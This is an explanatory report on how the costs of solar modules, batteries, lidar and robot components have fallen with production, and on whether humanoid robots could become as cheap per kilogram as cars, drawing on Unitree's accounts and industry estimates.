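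The solar shares for the whole period are also a poor guide to a large industry, because they divide up the fall in dollars, and $25 of the $28 fall happened before 2001. Costs fell by 86% before 2001 and by 74% afterwards, and bigger factories were the main cause of the later decline. In the cost model, doubling a factory's output lowers its labour, energy and equipment costs per module by 17%. These savings shrink once factories are too large to keep doubling.

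Production could still have caused much of the decline, because sales pay for research and justify larger factories. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies that expanded the solar market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, contributed about 60% of the fall in cost, assuming that private companies produced half of the research gains. If private research contributed nothing, the figure would be about 30%. Up to 23% of the fall came from progress outside the solar industry, including methods that chip makers had developed for growing and slicing silicon.

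### The silicon shortage of 2005–2008

Solar manufacturers used to make their wafers largely from silicon that chip makers had rejected. Around 2006 they began to need more polysilicon, the purified raw material, than chip makers did, and there was not enough. The spot price rose from a few tens of dollars per kilogram to more than $400 in 2008, though many manufacturers had long-term contracts at lower prices. Kavlak and colleagues' figures imply that a module used about 16 grams of silicon per watt in 2001. At that rate, every extra $100 per kilogram adds $1.60 to the cost of a watt, which was only $4.08 in total. Module prices stopped falling for several years even though production was growing fast.

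Polysilicon makers responded by building new plants, and by 2012 the price had fallen to $26 per kilogram. Solar manufacturers had also cut their use of silicon to about 5 grams per watt, which made them less vulnerable to another shortage.

After the shortage, the cost of modules returned to its earlier trend. It fell from $4.08 in 2001 to $1.08 in 2012, while cumulative capacity grew from 1–2 gigawatts to about 100. That gives a learning rate of 18–21%, close to the usual estimate of 20% since the 1970s. An analyst who fitted a curve only to the shortage years would have concluded that learning had stopped.

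### Lithium in 2022 and the price rise of 2026

The price of lithium carbonate in China rose from about 50,000 yuan per tonne at the start of 2021 to almost 600,000 in late 2022. A battery needs roughly 0.6 kg of it per kWh, so at spot prices the increase would have added nearly $50 per kWh. But BloombergNEF's average pack price rose by only about $10 per kWh, or 7%, to $151. It then fell to $139 in 2023 and $115 in 2024, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025).

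Whether battery pack prices have returned to trend depends on whether the trend is measured against time or cumulative production. After inflation, packs became about 18% cheaper a year between 2010 and 2021 but only about 9% cheaper a year between 2021 and 2025, so prices did not return to their earlier yearly trend. However, cumulative production of lithium-ion cells roughly quadrupled in those last four years, which means pack prices fell about 18% with each doubling. That is close to the long-run rate for cells, though well below the rate for packs in the 2010s, when the market for electric cars was new.

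BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributed the 2025 price to overcapacity, fierce competition and a shift towards lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries, which contain no nickel or cobalt. LFP packs averaged $81 per kWh, while packs with the main nickel-based chemistry averaged $128. A shift towards LFP can therefore lower the average even if no battery gets cheaper. At those prices, raising LFP's share from 40% to 60% would lower the average by 9%, slightly more than the 8% fall in BloombergNEF's overall average that year.

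The price of battery packs for stationary storage, which hold electricity for the grid or for buildings, fell by 45% in 2025 alone, to $70 per kilowatt-hour. At a 20% learning rate, a drop that large would require cumulative production to grow more than sixfold in a year. Most of it must therefore have come from causes other than learning, such as lower margins.

The average price of lithium-ion battery packs rose 5% in 2026, to $117 per kilowatt-hour, although BloombergNEF had expected another fall. It was the second annual increase since the survey began. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 price as $111 rather than $108 because it uses the new survey's dollars.

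Kothari reported in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that average battery prices rose by 16% in North America, to $145, and by 2% in China, to $88, but fell by 4% in Europe, to $130. The survey includes tariffs, which were one reason for the North American increase, so part of that rise does not reflect production costs. China also introduced a 2% consumption tax on lithium-ion batteries in September and reduced a tax rebate on exports.

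Demand was the other main cause. BloombergNEF forecast that energy storage deployments would grow 45% in 2026 (Colthorpe, 2026, *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*). The price of storage packs rose 23% to $89, while the price of electric vehicle packs rose only 2%. An article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026), describes a tight supply of LFP cells and higher material costs.

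The increase reversed less than a third of the previous year's drop in storage prices, leaving them about 32% below their 2024 level. BloombergNEF's battery analyst Evelina Stoikou told Kothari that prices had peaked early in 2026 and were now falling. Lithium carbonate has also fallen from about 210,000 yuan per tonne to about 80,000. An executive at the storage supplier Envision told 陆 that this could cut the cost of a storage system by more than 15%. BloombergNEF expects the average pack price to fall in 2027.

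### Solar modules sold at a loss

Chinese manufacturers built far more solar factories in the early 2020s than the world needed. By the end of 2024 they were exporting modules for about $0.10 a watt, and several of the largest, including LONGi, Tongwei, Trina Solar and JA Solar, reported heavy losses for the year.

Cumulative capacity had more than tripled since 2019, when the average price was $0.38. A learning rate of 20–24% would have cut the price to $0.24–0.26. The actual export price was less than half that, and the learning rate calculated from the 2019 average and the export price alone is 54%. The difference is partly because $0.38 was a world average and Chinese modules already sold for less.

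Losses explain surprisingly little of the rest. LONGi's loss in 2024 was about a tenth of its revenue, so it would have broken even at prices roughly a tenth higher, or $0.11 a watt. The true cost was somewhat higher, since many of its silicon suppliers were also losing money, but a break-even price would probably still have been well below the old trend line. Prices had not risen back to that line by 2025, when the Chinese government was pressing manufacturers to stop selling below cost. Even if prices recover, most of the decline since 2019 should remain.

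### Why these products are favourable cases

Solar modules and battery cells are small, and factories make enormous numbers of nearly identical copies. A typical solar factory produced about 17,000 modules a year in 1980 and 3.35 million in 2012. Typical output at a battery factory rose from 27 million cells a year to 120 million. At these volumes, an engineer can test a change on a few thousand units without risking much money, and saving one cent per unit is worthwhile.

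Manufacturers can also improve one part at a time. Ziegler and colleagues point out that battery makers could often replace an electrode material without redesigning the rest of the cell or the factory. They suggest that this modularity helps to explain the rapid decline in cost, as McNerney and colleagues' model of design complexity would predict. Nobody has yet measured it for batteries.

Small units also made it easier to find customers while prices were high. A satellite needs only a few panels and a camcorder needs one small battery, so buyers could pay hundreds of times today's price per watt for panels, or several thousand dollars per kilowatt-hour for batteries. As prices fell, solar panels spread to rooftops and power stations, and batteries spread to laptops, cars and the grid. Governments subsidised many of the purchases. This succession of buyers allowed lithium-ion production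 to double about 15 times between 1992 and 2016.

Few products have all these advantages, and researchers often study solar panels and batteries partly because they became so cheap. Their record is good evidence about other small, standardised products made in huge numbers, including the battery cells inside a robot. It is weaker evidence about a whole robot, because a robot combines many kinds of parts and its first buyers have to pay for a complete machine.

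## What does a robot cost to build, and which parts will get cheaper?

McKinsey, a consultancy, estimates in *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* that the parts of a humanoid, or human-shaped, robot cost roughly $30,000–150,000. Unitree, the Chinese company that sold the most humanoids in 2025, built its humanoids for about $8,500 each on average, but most were small and simple. The motors and gears in the joints usually cost more than anything else. Robot makers buy enough of the world's precision gears for their orders to push that cost down, but their orders for cameras and batteries are too small, compared with those of phone and car makers, to do the same.

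### How many robots the world makes

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated the output of five kinds of robot for Epoch AI.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 9% |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 29% |
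| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 22% |

When output grows at a steady rate, cumulative production doubles as often as yearly output does. At a 20% learning rate, humanoids would therefore get 36% cheaper each year and arms less than 3% cheaper.

The humanoid trend is the least reliable, because it starts from a few hundred machines and most buyers still want humanoids for research or publicity. Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more, though their total of 81,000 quadrupeds may be too high. They credit Unitree with about 40% of the market, but the 23,037 quadrupeds it sold in 2025 are only 28% of that total. If the 40% share is right, manufacturers worldwide made about 58,000.

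### The bill of materials

In McKinsey's breakdown, five main groups make up 85–90% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. The last column applies McKinsey's shares to a robot with $50,000 of parts.

| Group | Share of cost | In a $50,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | $20,000–30,000 |
| Sensors | 10–20% | $5,000–10,000 |
| Computers and control | 10–15% | $5,000–7,500 |
| Structure | 5–10% | $2,500–5,000 |
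| Batteries | 5–10% | $2,500–5,000 |

An actuator is a motor unit that moves one joint. humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) gives the same 40–60% share for actuators, so the two estimates may not be independent. McKinsey reports that many in the industry aim to spend less than $20,000 on parts per robot.

Unitree's average of $8,500 is the total cost of the humanoids it sold in 2025 divided by the number sold, calculated from the audited accounts in its stock-market prospectus. The average is far below McKinsey's range partly because Unitree designs and makes its own joints, and partly because its best-selling humanoid, the G1, is only about 1.3 metres tall.

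Across all Unitree's products, materials made up 82% of production costs in 2025, labour 8% and factory overheads 10%. Two years earlier, labour had made up 14%. Unitree credits more practised workers and more standardised assembly for part of the change. Halving the remaining labour would cut costs by only 4%, so most future savings have to come from the parts.

### Motors and reducers

Most robot motors are brushless, meaning that electronics switch the current between coils so that their magnetic field turns a ring of magnets. Cars, drones and power tools also use brushless motors, so robot makers could start with cheap designs. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, built a quadruped with low-cost brushless motors for his master's degree. In a 2018 MIT thesis, Ben Katz described a complete actuator, costing about $300, for a small quadruped.

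Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's supply of servo motors, which hold a commanded position or speed, could equip about 4.5 million humanoids a year, or about 100 million motors at 22 per robot. The supply of magnets is less secure, because China refines about 90% of the rare-earth metals used in them and its export licences have already disrupted supply.

A motor spins fast but with little force, so most joints also need a reducer, a precision gear that reduces speed and increases torque (turning force). With a 100:1 reducer, a motor that turns 3,000 times a minute with a torque of 1 newton-metre can turn a joint 30 times a minute with about 80 newton-metres, allowing for friction.

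Three types of reducer are common:

- **Planetary reducers** have small gears that circle a central one. They are strong and fairly simple, and suit legs.
- **Cycloidal reducers** have a disc that rolls around inside a ring of pins. Designers often use them in elbows.
- **Strain wave reducers**, also called harmonic drives, fit in tight spaces such as wrists. An oval plug bends a thin steel cup against a toothed ring. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, the cup shifts by two teeth for each turn of the plug, which gives a ratio of 100:1.

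The steel cup bends twice in every turn of the motor, so it needs very accurate teeth and metal that resists fatigue. McKinsey expects production of these reducers to be hard to scale up because suppliers need special tools, careful measurement and long trials with each customer. Denain and Rivière are more optimistic, noting that reducers need accuracy in micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. They consider it reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and at least quadruple by 2030.

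| Reducer | Made per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids that supply could equip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

These ceilings assume that humanoids get every reducer in the world, including those that industrial arms now use, and that their hands are simple. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its latest hands, so robots like it could need more than three times as many reducers. The American robot maker Figure plans on fewer actuators. According to The Robot Report, it says its suppliers can scale to 100,000 robots or 3 million actuators in four years, which is 30 per robot.

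Designers can also avoid the scarcest types of gear. Humanoid.guide describes legs with gear ratios of only 5:1 to 10:1, compared with 50:1 to 160:1 in arms. A low ratio requires a stronger motor but allows a simpler gear. It also lets the leg yield when it hits the ground, so the impact doesn't damage the gear's teeth.

Reducer makers mostly negotiate prices privately, so little price history is public. Chinese suppliers are undercutting the established Japanese ones by accepting lower margins as well as by investing in new factories, so only part of the fall in prices reflects lower costs.

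### Roller screws and force sensors

A planetary roller screw turns a motor's rotation into a straight push. Threaded rollers between the screw and its nut share the load, so it can carry more than an ordinary screw of the same size. Few companies make them, lead times are long, and no large related industry is bringing the cost down. Denain and Rivière estimate that current output could equip 1.5 million humanoids a year. Robots that use only rotary joints don't need these screws.

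Force sensors measure how hard a robot is pushing or gripping. The most capable kind measures forces along three directions and twisting around each, and typically costs thousands of dollars. The metal body is small and cheap to machine, but the supplier has to load each sensor in many directions and record its response. McKinsey says little of this work is automated and it gets almost no help from the car or phone industries. Current output of torque sensors, which are simpler, could equip 1.25 million humanoids a year.

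Software can replace some of these sensors. In a joint with a low gear ratio, it can estimate the force on the limb fairly well from the motor's current, so the robot doesn't need a separate force sensor.

### Cameras, computers and batteries

Factories make about 7 billion cameras a year, largely for phones, and a basic module costs a few dollars. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of that output. Cameras that measure depth used to cost thousands of dollars. Microsoft's Kinect, a games accessory with a depth camera, brought the price down to $150 in 2010, and robotics laboratories soon bought it too.

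The robot's computer interprets the camera images and plans its movements. Many robot makers buy Nvidia's Jetson modules, which draw on the same chip technology as its data-centre products. The developer kit for the top model cost $1,999 in 2022, and the kit for its successor cost $3,499 in 2025. Nvidia advertised 7.5 times the AI performance for the newer model, so the price per operation fell by about 77%, though part of the gain came from less precise arithmetic.

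Batteries have become cheaper mainly because of sales of phones and cars. At recent average pack prices, the 2 kWh a humanoid might carry would cost less than $250. McKinsey's cost shares imply $2,500–5,000 for the battery in a $50,000 robot. Small orders, custom shapes, control electronics and safety tests probably explain much of the gap. Larger orders could close some of it even if battery factories became no more efficient.

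### Lidar

A lidar sensor maps its surroundings in three dimensions by timing the reflections of laser pulses. In the late 2000s, experimental self-driving cars carried a spinning 64-laser sensor from the American company Velodyne that cost about $75,000. In 2014 Velodyne introduced a model with 16 lasers for $7,999, and in January 2018 it halved the price to $3,999. The Chinese company Hesai announced in late 2024 that its next sensor for ordinary cars would cost less than $200.

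The price fell 99.7%, from $75,000 to $200, but the first sensor covered every direction and the last covers only the area ahead. The 2018 price cut is a fairer comparison because the product stayed the same, although Velodyne may have accepted a lower margin to make part of the cut.

Hesai's annual results give a rough learning rate.

| Year | Lidars shipped | Total shipped so far | Revenue per lidar |
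|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 80,000 | 103,000 | 14,900 yuan |
| 2023 | 222,000 | 325,000 | 8,500 yuan |
| 2024 | 502,000 | 827,000 | 4,100 yuan |

Hesai's cumulative lidar shipments doubled three times between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, and its revenue per lidar fell by 72%, or about 35% per doubling. Its gross margin was around 40% in both years, so lower margins don't explain the fall.

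A change of customers explains part of it. Robotaxi companies used to buy a large share of Hesai's sensors and needed long range in all directions, while carmakers buy smaller sensors. Much of the rest comes from redesign. The old Velodyne sensor contained dozens of separate lasers and detectors that someone had to align, whereas newer sensors put many of them on a few chips. Larger orders also spread the cost of designing those chips over more units.

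Carmakers paid for most of this progress. Hesai and RoboSense together shipped just over a million lidars in 2024, about 60 times the number of humanoid robots made worldwide in 2025.

### Why parts get cheaper at different speeds

If factories made a million humanoids a year, each with 22 reducers and a 2 kWh battery, they would need 2 million kWh of batteries, or 0.1% of the roughly 2 billion kWh the world already makes each year. They would also need 22 million reducers, more than the 17 million precision reducers now made in a year.

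The effect on cost is just as uneven. Over five years, these robots would add 10 million kWh to the roughly 10 billion kWh of batteries ever made. At a 20% learning rate, that lowers the cost of a battery by 0.03%. The total number of precision reducers ever made is uncertain, but if it is 100 million, the robots would add 110 million in the same five years and lower the cost of a reducer by 21% at the same learning rate. Batteries may still become much cheaper in those five years, but that depends on sales of cars and grid storage.

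A robot has no fixed learning rate if some of its parts get cheaper as more robots are built and others get cheaper over time regardless. For example, a robot might have $50,000 of parts, with half the cost in parts that get 20% cheaper each time the number of robots built doubles, and half in parts that get 5% cheaper each year however many robots are built.

| Time taken for five doublings | Robot parts | Inherited parts | Total | Apparent learning rate |
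|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $8,192 | $14,968 | $23,160 | 14.3% |
| 5 years | $8,192 | $19,345 | $27,537 | 11.2% |
| 1 year | $8,192 | $23,750 | $31,942 | 8.6% |

The faster robot production grows, the lower the learning rate appears, because the inherited parts have less time to improve. A rate measured during slow growth would overstate the learning rate in a sudden boom, unless the boom also increased production of the inherited parts.

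### Industrial arms and the 50% claim

Industrial arms have the longest price record of any robot. The economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels report in *Robots at Work* (2018) that the average price of an arm in six rich countries roughly halved between 1990 and 2005. The quality-adjusted price fell further, by about four-fifths, because newer arms are typically faster and more precise.

The best-known learning rate for robots, roughly 50% per doubling, is much higher than the rate for most products. It comes from *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* (Korus, 2017), written for the investment firm ARK. ARK later repeated the figure in a yearly outlook, according to Morningstar's *8 Big Claims in Cathie Wood's ARK Invest Outlook*. Korus charts the trend but publishes no table of the prices and quantities behind it, and ARK Invest (2024) offers the data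 for its robotics forecasts only on request.

The 50% learning rate may come from a single doubling of cumulative sales. Korus says that prices fell by about half in a decade while robot makers' margins stayed fairly stable, and sales data from the International Federation of Robotics suggest that the total number of arms ever sold roughly doubled over the same period. But prices would also have halved if they had fallen by 7% a year for reasons unrelated to output, such as cheaper electronics.

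In ARK's forecasts for 2025, Korus expected arms to cost less than $11,000 and sales to reach 3.4 million, but actual output was about 570,000, a sixth of that. The consultancy Deloitte expects sales of 1 million robots and revenue of $21 billion in 2030, almost twice the revenue of 2024. Revenue per robot is about $20,000 in both 2024 and the 2030 forecast, close to the $24,000 that Boston Consulting Group had predicted for 2025 and ARK had dismissed as too conservative.

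In 2017 dollars, $20,000 is about $16,000. Korus's forecast implies a starting price of $22,000–27,500, so arms became 27–42% cheaper while cumulative sales roughly doubled again. That is a large fall, but less than 50%, and the passage of time could again explain much of it.

ARK Invest's *ARK Disrupt Issue 169* also compares Baxter, a two-armed robot that sold for $25,000 in 2012, with a research robot that engineers at Berkeley thought they could produce for $5,000. It infers that costs fell by 20% a year, but the machines have little in common, and the comparison is between a selling price and a hoped-for production cost.

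Over many doublings, a cost forecast depends heavily on the learning rate. *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (Interesting Engineering, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects a humanoid's cost to fall from about $200,000 today to $50,000 in 2050, when a billion are in use. The world had made about 20,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, so reaching a billion would take 15.6 doublings, and the forecast implies a learning rate of 8.5%. The same robot would cost about $6,000 at a learning rate of 20%, and $4 at ARK's 50%.

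### Unitree's prices and costs

Unitree is unusual in having published both its prices and its costs. The averages below are its revenue and cost of sales, each divided by the number of robots sold.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
| Average cost (yuan) | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |
| Gross margin | 88% | 69% | 63% |
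| Quadrupeds sold | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average price (yuan) | 38,300 | 32,300 | 30,300 |
| Average cost (yuan) | 21,500 | 15,600 | 13,100 |
| Gross margin | 44% | 52% | 57% |

The average humanoid sold for 72% less in 2025 than in 2023 but cost only 16% less to make. In 2023, when buyers had few alternatives, Unitree sold five full-size H1 robots and could charge eight times what they cost to make. It then introduced the smaller G1 and cut prices as competitors appeared.

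By contrast, the average cost of a quadruped fell by 39% in two years and its price by only 21%, so Unitree kept part of the saving. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that the company sold 2,403 quadrupeds in 2022. Cumulative sales since the start of that year doubled 2.7 times between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so the cost fell by about 17% per doubling and the price by 8%. Including quadrupeds sold before 2022 would make both rates somewhat higher.

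The learning rate for humanoids depends on which robots count as experience. The average cost of Unitree's humanoids fell by 23% in 2025, or 7% for each doubling of the total number of humanoids it had sold. But its humanoids share parts with its quadrupeds, and if every robot it had sold since 2022 counts, there were fewer doublings and the rate is 15%. Both figures also reflect a shift in sales toward the cheaper G1, so they don't measure learning alone.

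List prices are even harder to compare. A Chinese teaching case from 中国管理案例共享中心 gives 16,000 yuan for Unitree's Go1 quadruped in 2021 and 9,997 yuan for the Go2 in 2023, but these are the cheapest versions of two different designs. The G1 humanoid started at 85,000 yuan, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*, about half the average price of the humanoids Unitree sold in 2025. The R1, launched that year from $5,900, is smaller than the G1.

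Robots vary in ability as much as in size. Entry-level four-legged robots now cost about $1,600, while the American company Boston Dynamics launched Spot at $74,500. But Spot can carry 14 kg of equipment around an industrial site, and the cheapest four-legged robots are closer to toys.

Direct subsidies explain little of Unitree's low prices. Government grants equalled about 4% of its revenue in 2023 and 1% in 2025. Its accounts don't show whether its suppliers received government help, or how many of its customers bought robots with public money.

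SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that an identical robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. Moving production from the United States to China would cut the cost by about 55%, and this one-off saving would look like learning in a price series that spans the move.

Unitree's prices could also fall much further without any progress in manufacturing. KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?* puts the average gross margin of Unitree's listed Chinese competitors at 37%. If competition reduced the margin on Unitree's humanoids to that level, their average price would drop 42%, from 166,400 to about 97,000 yuan, at the same production cost.

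## Could robots become as cheap per kilogram as cars?

A new car sells for about $20–25 per kilogram, but about $100 per kilogram is a more defensible estimate for robots made by the million, because the products most like robots cost more per kilogram than cars. At $100 per kilogram, a 60 kg humanoid would cost $6,000. Some writers on AI base their estimates on cars, since cars are also complex machines with motors and electronics. At $20 per kilogram, the same robot would cost $1,200, a small fraction of what full-size humanoids cost now.

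### Shulman's and Todd's versions

In a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who studies the economic effects of advanced AI, said that carmakers produce over 60 million cars a year and take in more than $2 trillion. If they produced the same mass of robots instead, he said, they could make a billion human-sized ones a year. He thought cars were worth "somewhat less" per kilogram than high-end robots. If a car weighs 1,500 kg, his figures work out to about $22 per kilogram for cars.

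Shulman's wider argument doesn't need robots to become that cheap. He started with a $50,000 industrial robot and supposed that mass production, better designs and automated engineering could cut its cost tenfold. He then raised capital costs tenfold, because an industry that doubles every year has to recover most of a factory's cost in the first year instead of over ten. Even a $50,000 robot would pay for itself within months if it did work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year. In a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he put industrial robots at $50,000–100,000 and again expected them to pay for themselves in under a year.

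Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), used mass to estimate a price:

1. A humanoid costs about $100,000 when factories make 10,000 a year.
2. Ten doublings of production at a 20% learning rate cut that to about $10,000, roughly what a car costs to make.
3. A humanoid uses about a tenth of the materials in a car, so it might eventually cost $1,000.
4. Parts for fine movement may stay hard to make, so he doubled the figure to $2,000.

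The third step is better read as a separate estimate of where the price might end up, not as a further stage of learning. A humanoid already weighs far less than a car when it costs $100,000, so its low mass can't make it cheaper later. Todd also gives the robot's mass as 80 kg and the car's as 1,500 kg, a ratio of about 5% rather than 10%. His $2,000 robot therefore costs $25 per kilogram, nearly four times the figure for his $10,000 car.

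The learning curve alone leads to a similar result if it continues for long enough. Going from 10,000 robots a year to the billion that Todd thinks buyers might want takes 16.6 doublings. At a 20% learning rate, that would lower the cost of a robot to about $2,500, but at 10% it would still be about $17,000.

A post on the Lifeboat Foundation website makes a cruder version of the calculation, scaling a $30,000 Tesla Model Y down to one-thirtieth to get $1,000 for a robot's hardware.

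### Present prices per kilogram

Car prices per kilogram vary widely. New cars in the United States sold for an average of about $50,000 in late 2025 and weigh about two tonnes on average, so they cost about $25 per kilogram. BYD's Seagull, a small Chinese electric car, costs about $8 per kilogram in its home market. A Porsche 911 costs more than $80 per kilogram, although it contains mostly the same kinds of parts.

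Robots cost much more per kilogram than cars. The prices below are starting prices, except the H1's, which is the average price Unitree received in 2023.

| Robot | Price | Mass | Price per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, quadruped | $1,600 | 15 kg | $107 |
| Noetix Bumi, child-sized humanoid | $1,400 | 12 kg | $117 |
| Unitree R1, small humanoid | $5,900 | 25 kg | $236 |
| Unitree G1, mid-sized humanoid | $11,800 | 35 kg | $337 |
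| 1X NEO, household humanoid | $20,000 | 30 kg | $667 |
| Unitree H1, full-size humanoid | $82,400 | 47 kg | $1,750 |
| Boston Dynamics Spot, quadruped | $74,500 | 33 kg | $2,260 |

Industrial customers pay prices near the bottom of the table. The Chinese company UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids for $87.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to KrASIA's *UBTech’s full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026). That is about $95,000 each, including services, or roughly $1,400 per kilogram if each weighs 70 kg. One leading developer told The Robot Report that its humanoid cost several hundred thousand dollars.

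Production costs are a fairer comparison than prices, because carmakers earn thin margins and Unitree doesn't. Its humanoids cost an average of $8,500 to make in 2025. Most were G1s, and at the G1's 35 kg that is about $240 per kilogram.

The H1s that Unitree sold in 2023 cost about $10,200 each to make, or $216 per kilogram. So the cost per robot fell between 2023 and 2025, while the cost per kilogram, if anything, rose. Removing metal from a robot saves little money if the joints stay, and the G1, though 12 kg lighter than the H1, has at least 22 joints in its arms and legs, compared with the H1's 18.

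The cumulative production needed to reach each benchmark depends heavily on the learning rate, given a starting point of $240 per kilogram and about 20,000 humanoids made by the end of 2025.

| Target | At a 20% learning rate | At a 10% learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per kg | 300,000 humanoids | 6 million |
| $20 per kg | 45 million humanoids | 250 billion |

At a 10% learning rate, the world would have to make about 30 humanoids per person before they became as cheap per kilogram as cars.

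### Joints, gears and factory space

More than half of a car's mass is steel, much of it in large stamped or cast pieces, and glass, rubber and plastic make up a good part of the rest. A humanoid has few cheap, heavy parts like these. It needs 20–40 reducers, according to Denain and Rivière, as well as a motor, position sensors and control electronics for each joint.

Readers of Todd's essay raised this objection in *how quickly could robots scale up*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One wanted a large adjustment for the robot's many motors and joints, and Todd agreed that doubling the cost was reasonable. Whether doubling is enough depends on how much of the robot is difficult to make. If a tenth of its mass costs ten times as much per kilogram as a car and the rest costs the same as a car, the average is 1.9 times the car's cost. If half the mass costs ten times as much, the average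 is 5.5 times the car's $20 per kilogram, or $110.

If a robot has 30 joints and actuators account for half its cost, in line with McKinsey's estimate, a $1,200 robot leaves $20 for each complete actuator and a $6,000 robot leaves $100. The low-cost actuator that Katz described in 2018 cost about $300. Mass production could plausibly bring that down to $100, but $20 would have to cover a motor, a gear, a sensor and electronics that together can hold up a limb.

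Another participant in the LessWrong discussion defended the comparison with cars. Tesla makes both cars and robots, the basic components are similar, and neither product needs a clean room or exotic materials. Carmakers also need huge casting presses, which robot makers don't. An automatic gearbox contains several sets of planetary gears but accounts for only a small part of a car's price. Precise gears can therefore be cheap in large volumes, although a robot has many more of them per kilogram than a car does.

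A robot also needs about as much factory space as a much heavier car, which suggests that it takes about as much work to make. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, compared with 0.1 cars in a car factory. For a 60 kg robot, that is about 5 kg of product per square foot, against 150 kg for cars. If converted car plants achieved only this rate, they would replace the 90 million cars the world makes each year with about 80 million robots, far fewer than a billion. The estimate is uncertain because it assumes that Agility Robotics' Oregon factory, which currently makes 150–500 robots a year, will reach 60% of its target of 10,000.

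### Other products on the same scale

The retail prices here are approximate.

| Product | Price | Mass | Price per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic motorcycle in India | $900 | 112 kg | $8 |
| Washing machine | $600 | 70 kg | $9 |
| Large industrial arm | $50,000 | 1,000 kg | $50 |
| Cordless drill with battery | $100 | 1.6 kg | $60 |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | $250 | 3.5 kg | $70 |
| Office photocopier | $10,000 | 100 kg | $100 |
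| Hard disk drive | $100 | 0.65 kg | $150 |
| Laptop | $700 | 1.5 kg | $470 |
| Small camera drone | $300 | 0.25 kg | $1,200 |
| Small arm for work beside people | $35,000 | 21 kg | $1,700 |
| Mid-range phone | $400 | 0.19 kg | $2,100 |

Shulman remarked that cars are worth somewhat less per kilogram than high-end robots. This is true of the large arms used in car factories, which cost about twice as much per kilogram as cars, but not of small arms or humanoids. Much of a large arm's mass is the iron or steel structure that keeps it stiff, and a walking robot can't carry a structure that heavy.

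A cordless drill is closer to a robot's joint than a laptop, phone or drone is, since it combines a motor, planetary gears, a battery and electronics. Its gears are too loose for an accurate arm, though, and it runs for only minutes at a time. Laptops and phones are poor comparisons because most of their value is in chips and screens. Drones have powerful motors but usually no gears, and their designers pay a lot to save each gram.

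The best comparison is the entry-level quadruped, which has twelve powered joints, a computer and a battery. Unitree's quadrupeds cost an average of about $1,800 to make in 2025. Since its current models weigh at least 15 kg, the average cost can't be much more than $120 per kilogram. Unitree reached that cost while selling only 23,000 a year, so $100 per kilogram looks achievable for a simple humanoid made in much larger numbers. A working humanoid also needs hands and stronger joints, which could keep its cost above $100 per kilogram for longer.

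One reader of Todd's essay thought even this kind of comparison was too generous. He suggested comparing robots with multi-joint medical robots and the chambers of chip-making machines, which cost about $3 million each, because robots also need tight tolerances and individual calibration. But manufacturers make those machines in small numbers for customers who can't accept failure. Tight tolerances don't always make a product expensive. A hard disk positions a moving arm over tracks less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre apart, and factories have made hard disks by the hundred million for around $100 each.

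### Simpler robots

Designers can also leave out difficult parts. Replacing the latest hands on Tesla's Optimus with two single-motor grippers would cut its actuators from 78 to 30. Denain and Rivière note that Physical Intelligence, a company that develops software for robots, has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers, and that warehouse and light factory work often doesn't require full dexterity. Shulman says wheels can replace legs in many places. He also thinks hands are expensive partly because nobody has had software good enough to justify making them in large numbers.

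The LessWrong participant who defended the comparison with cars had in mind a modest robot that might need to be plugged in often, work at half speed because of its thick fingers, and wear out after a year. These lower requirements allow looser gears, fewer sensors and cheaper materials. They also reduce the robot's value, since two half-speed robots at $3,000 each cost as much as one full-speed robot at $6,000 and take up more floor space.

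A robot's price per kilogram can fall even when its total price rises. If a $6,000, 60 kg robot gets a heavier steel base that adds 40 kg and $100, its price per kilogram falls from $100 to $61.

### Running life and repairs

The car benchmark is most useful as an optimistic lower limit on robot costs. A humanoid that costs much less than $20 per kilogram would have to be cheaper to make per kilogram than a typical car, despite having many more joints. The benchmark doesn't set an upper limit on costs or show when robots might reach the lower one. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expected it to take 10–20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or more affordable, easily repaired robots.

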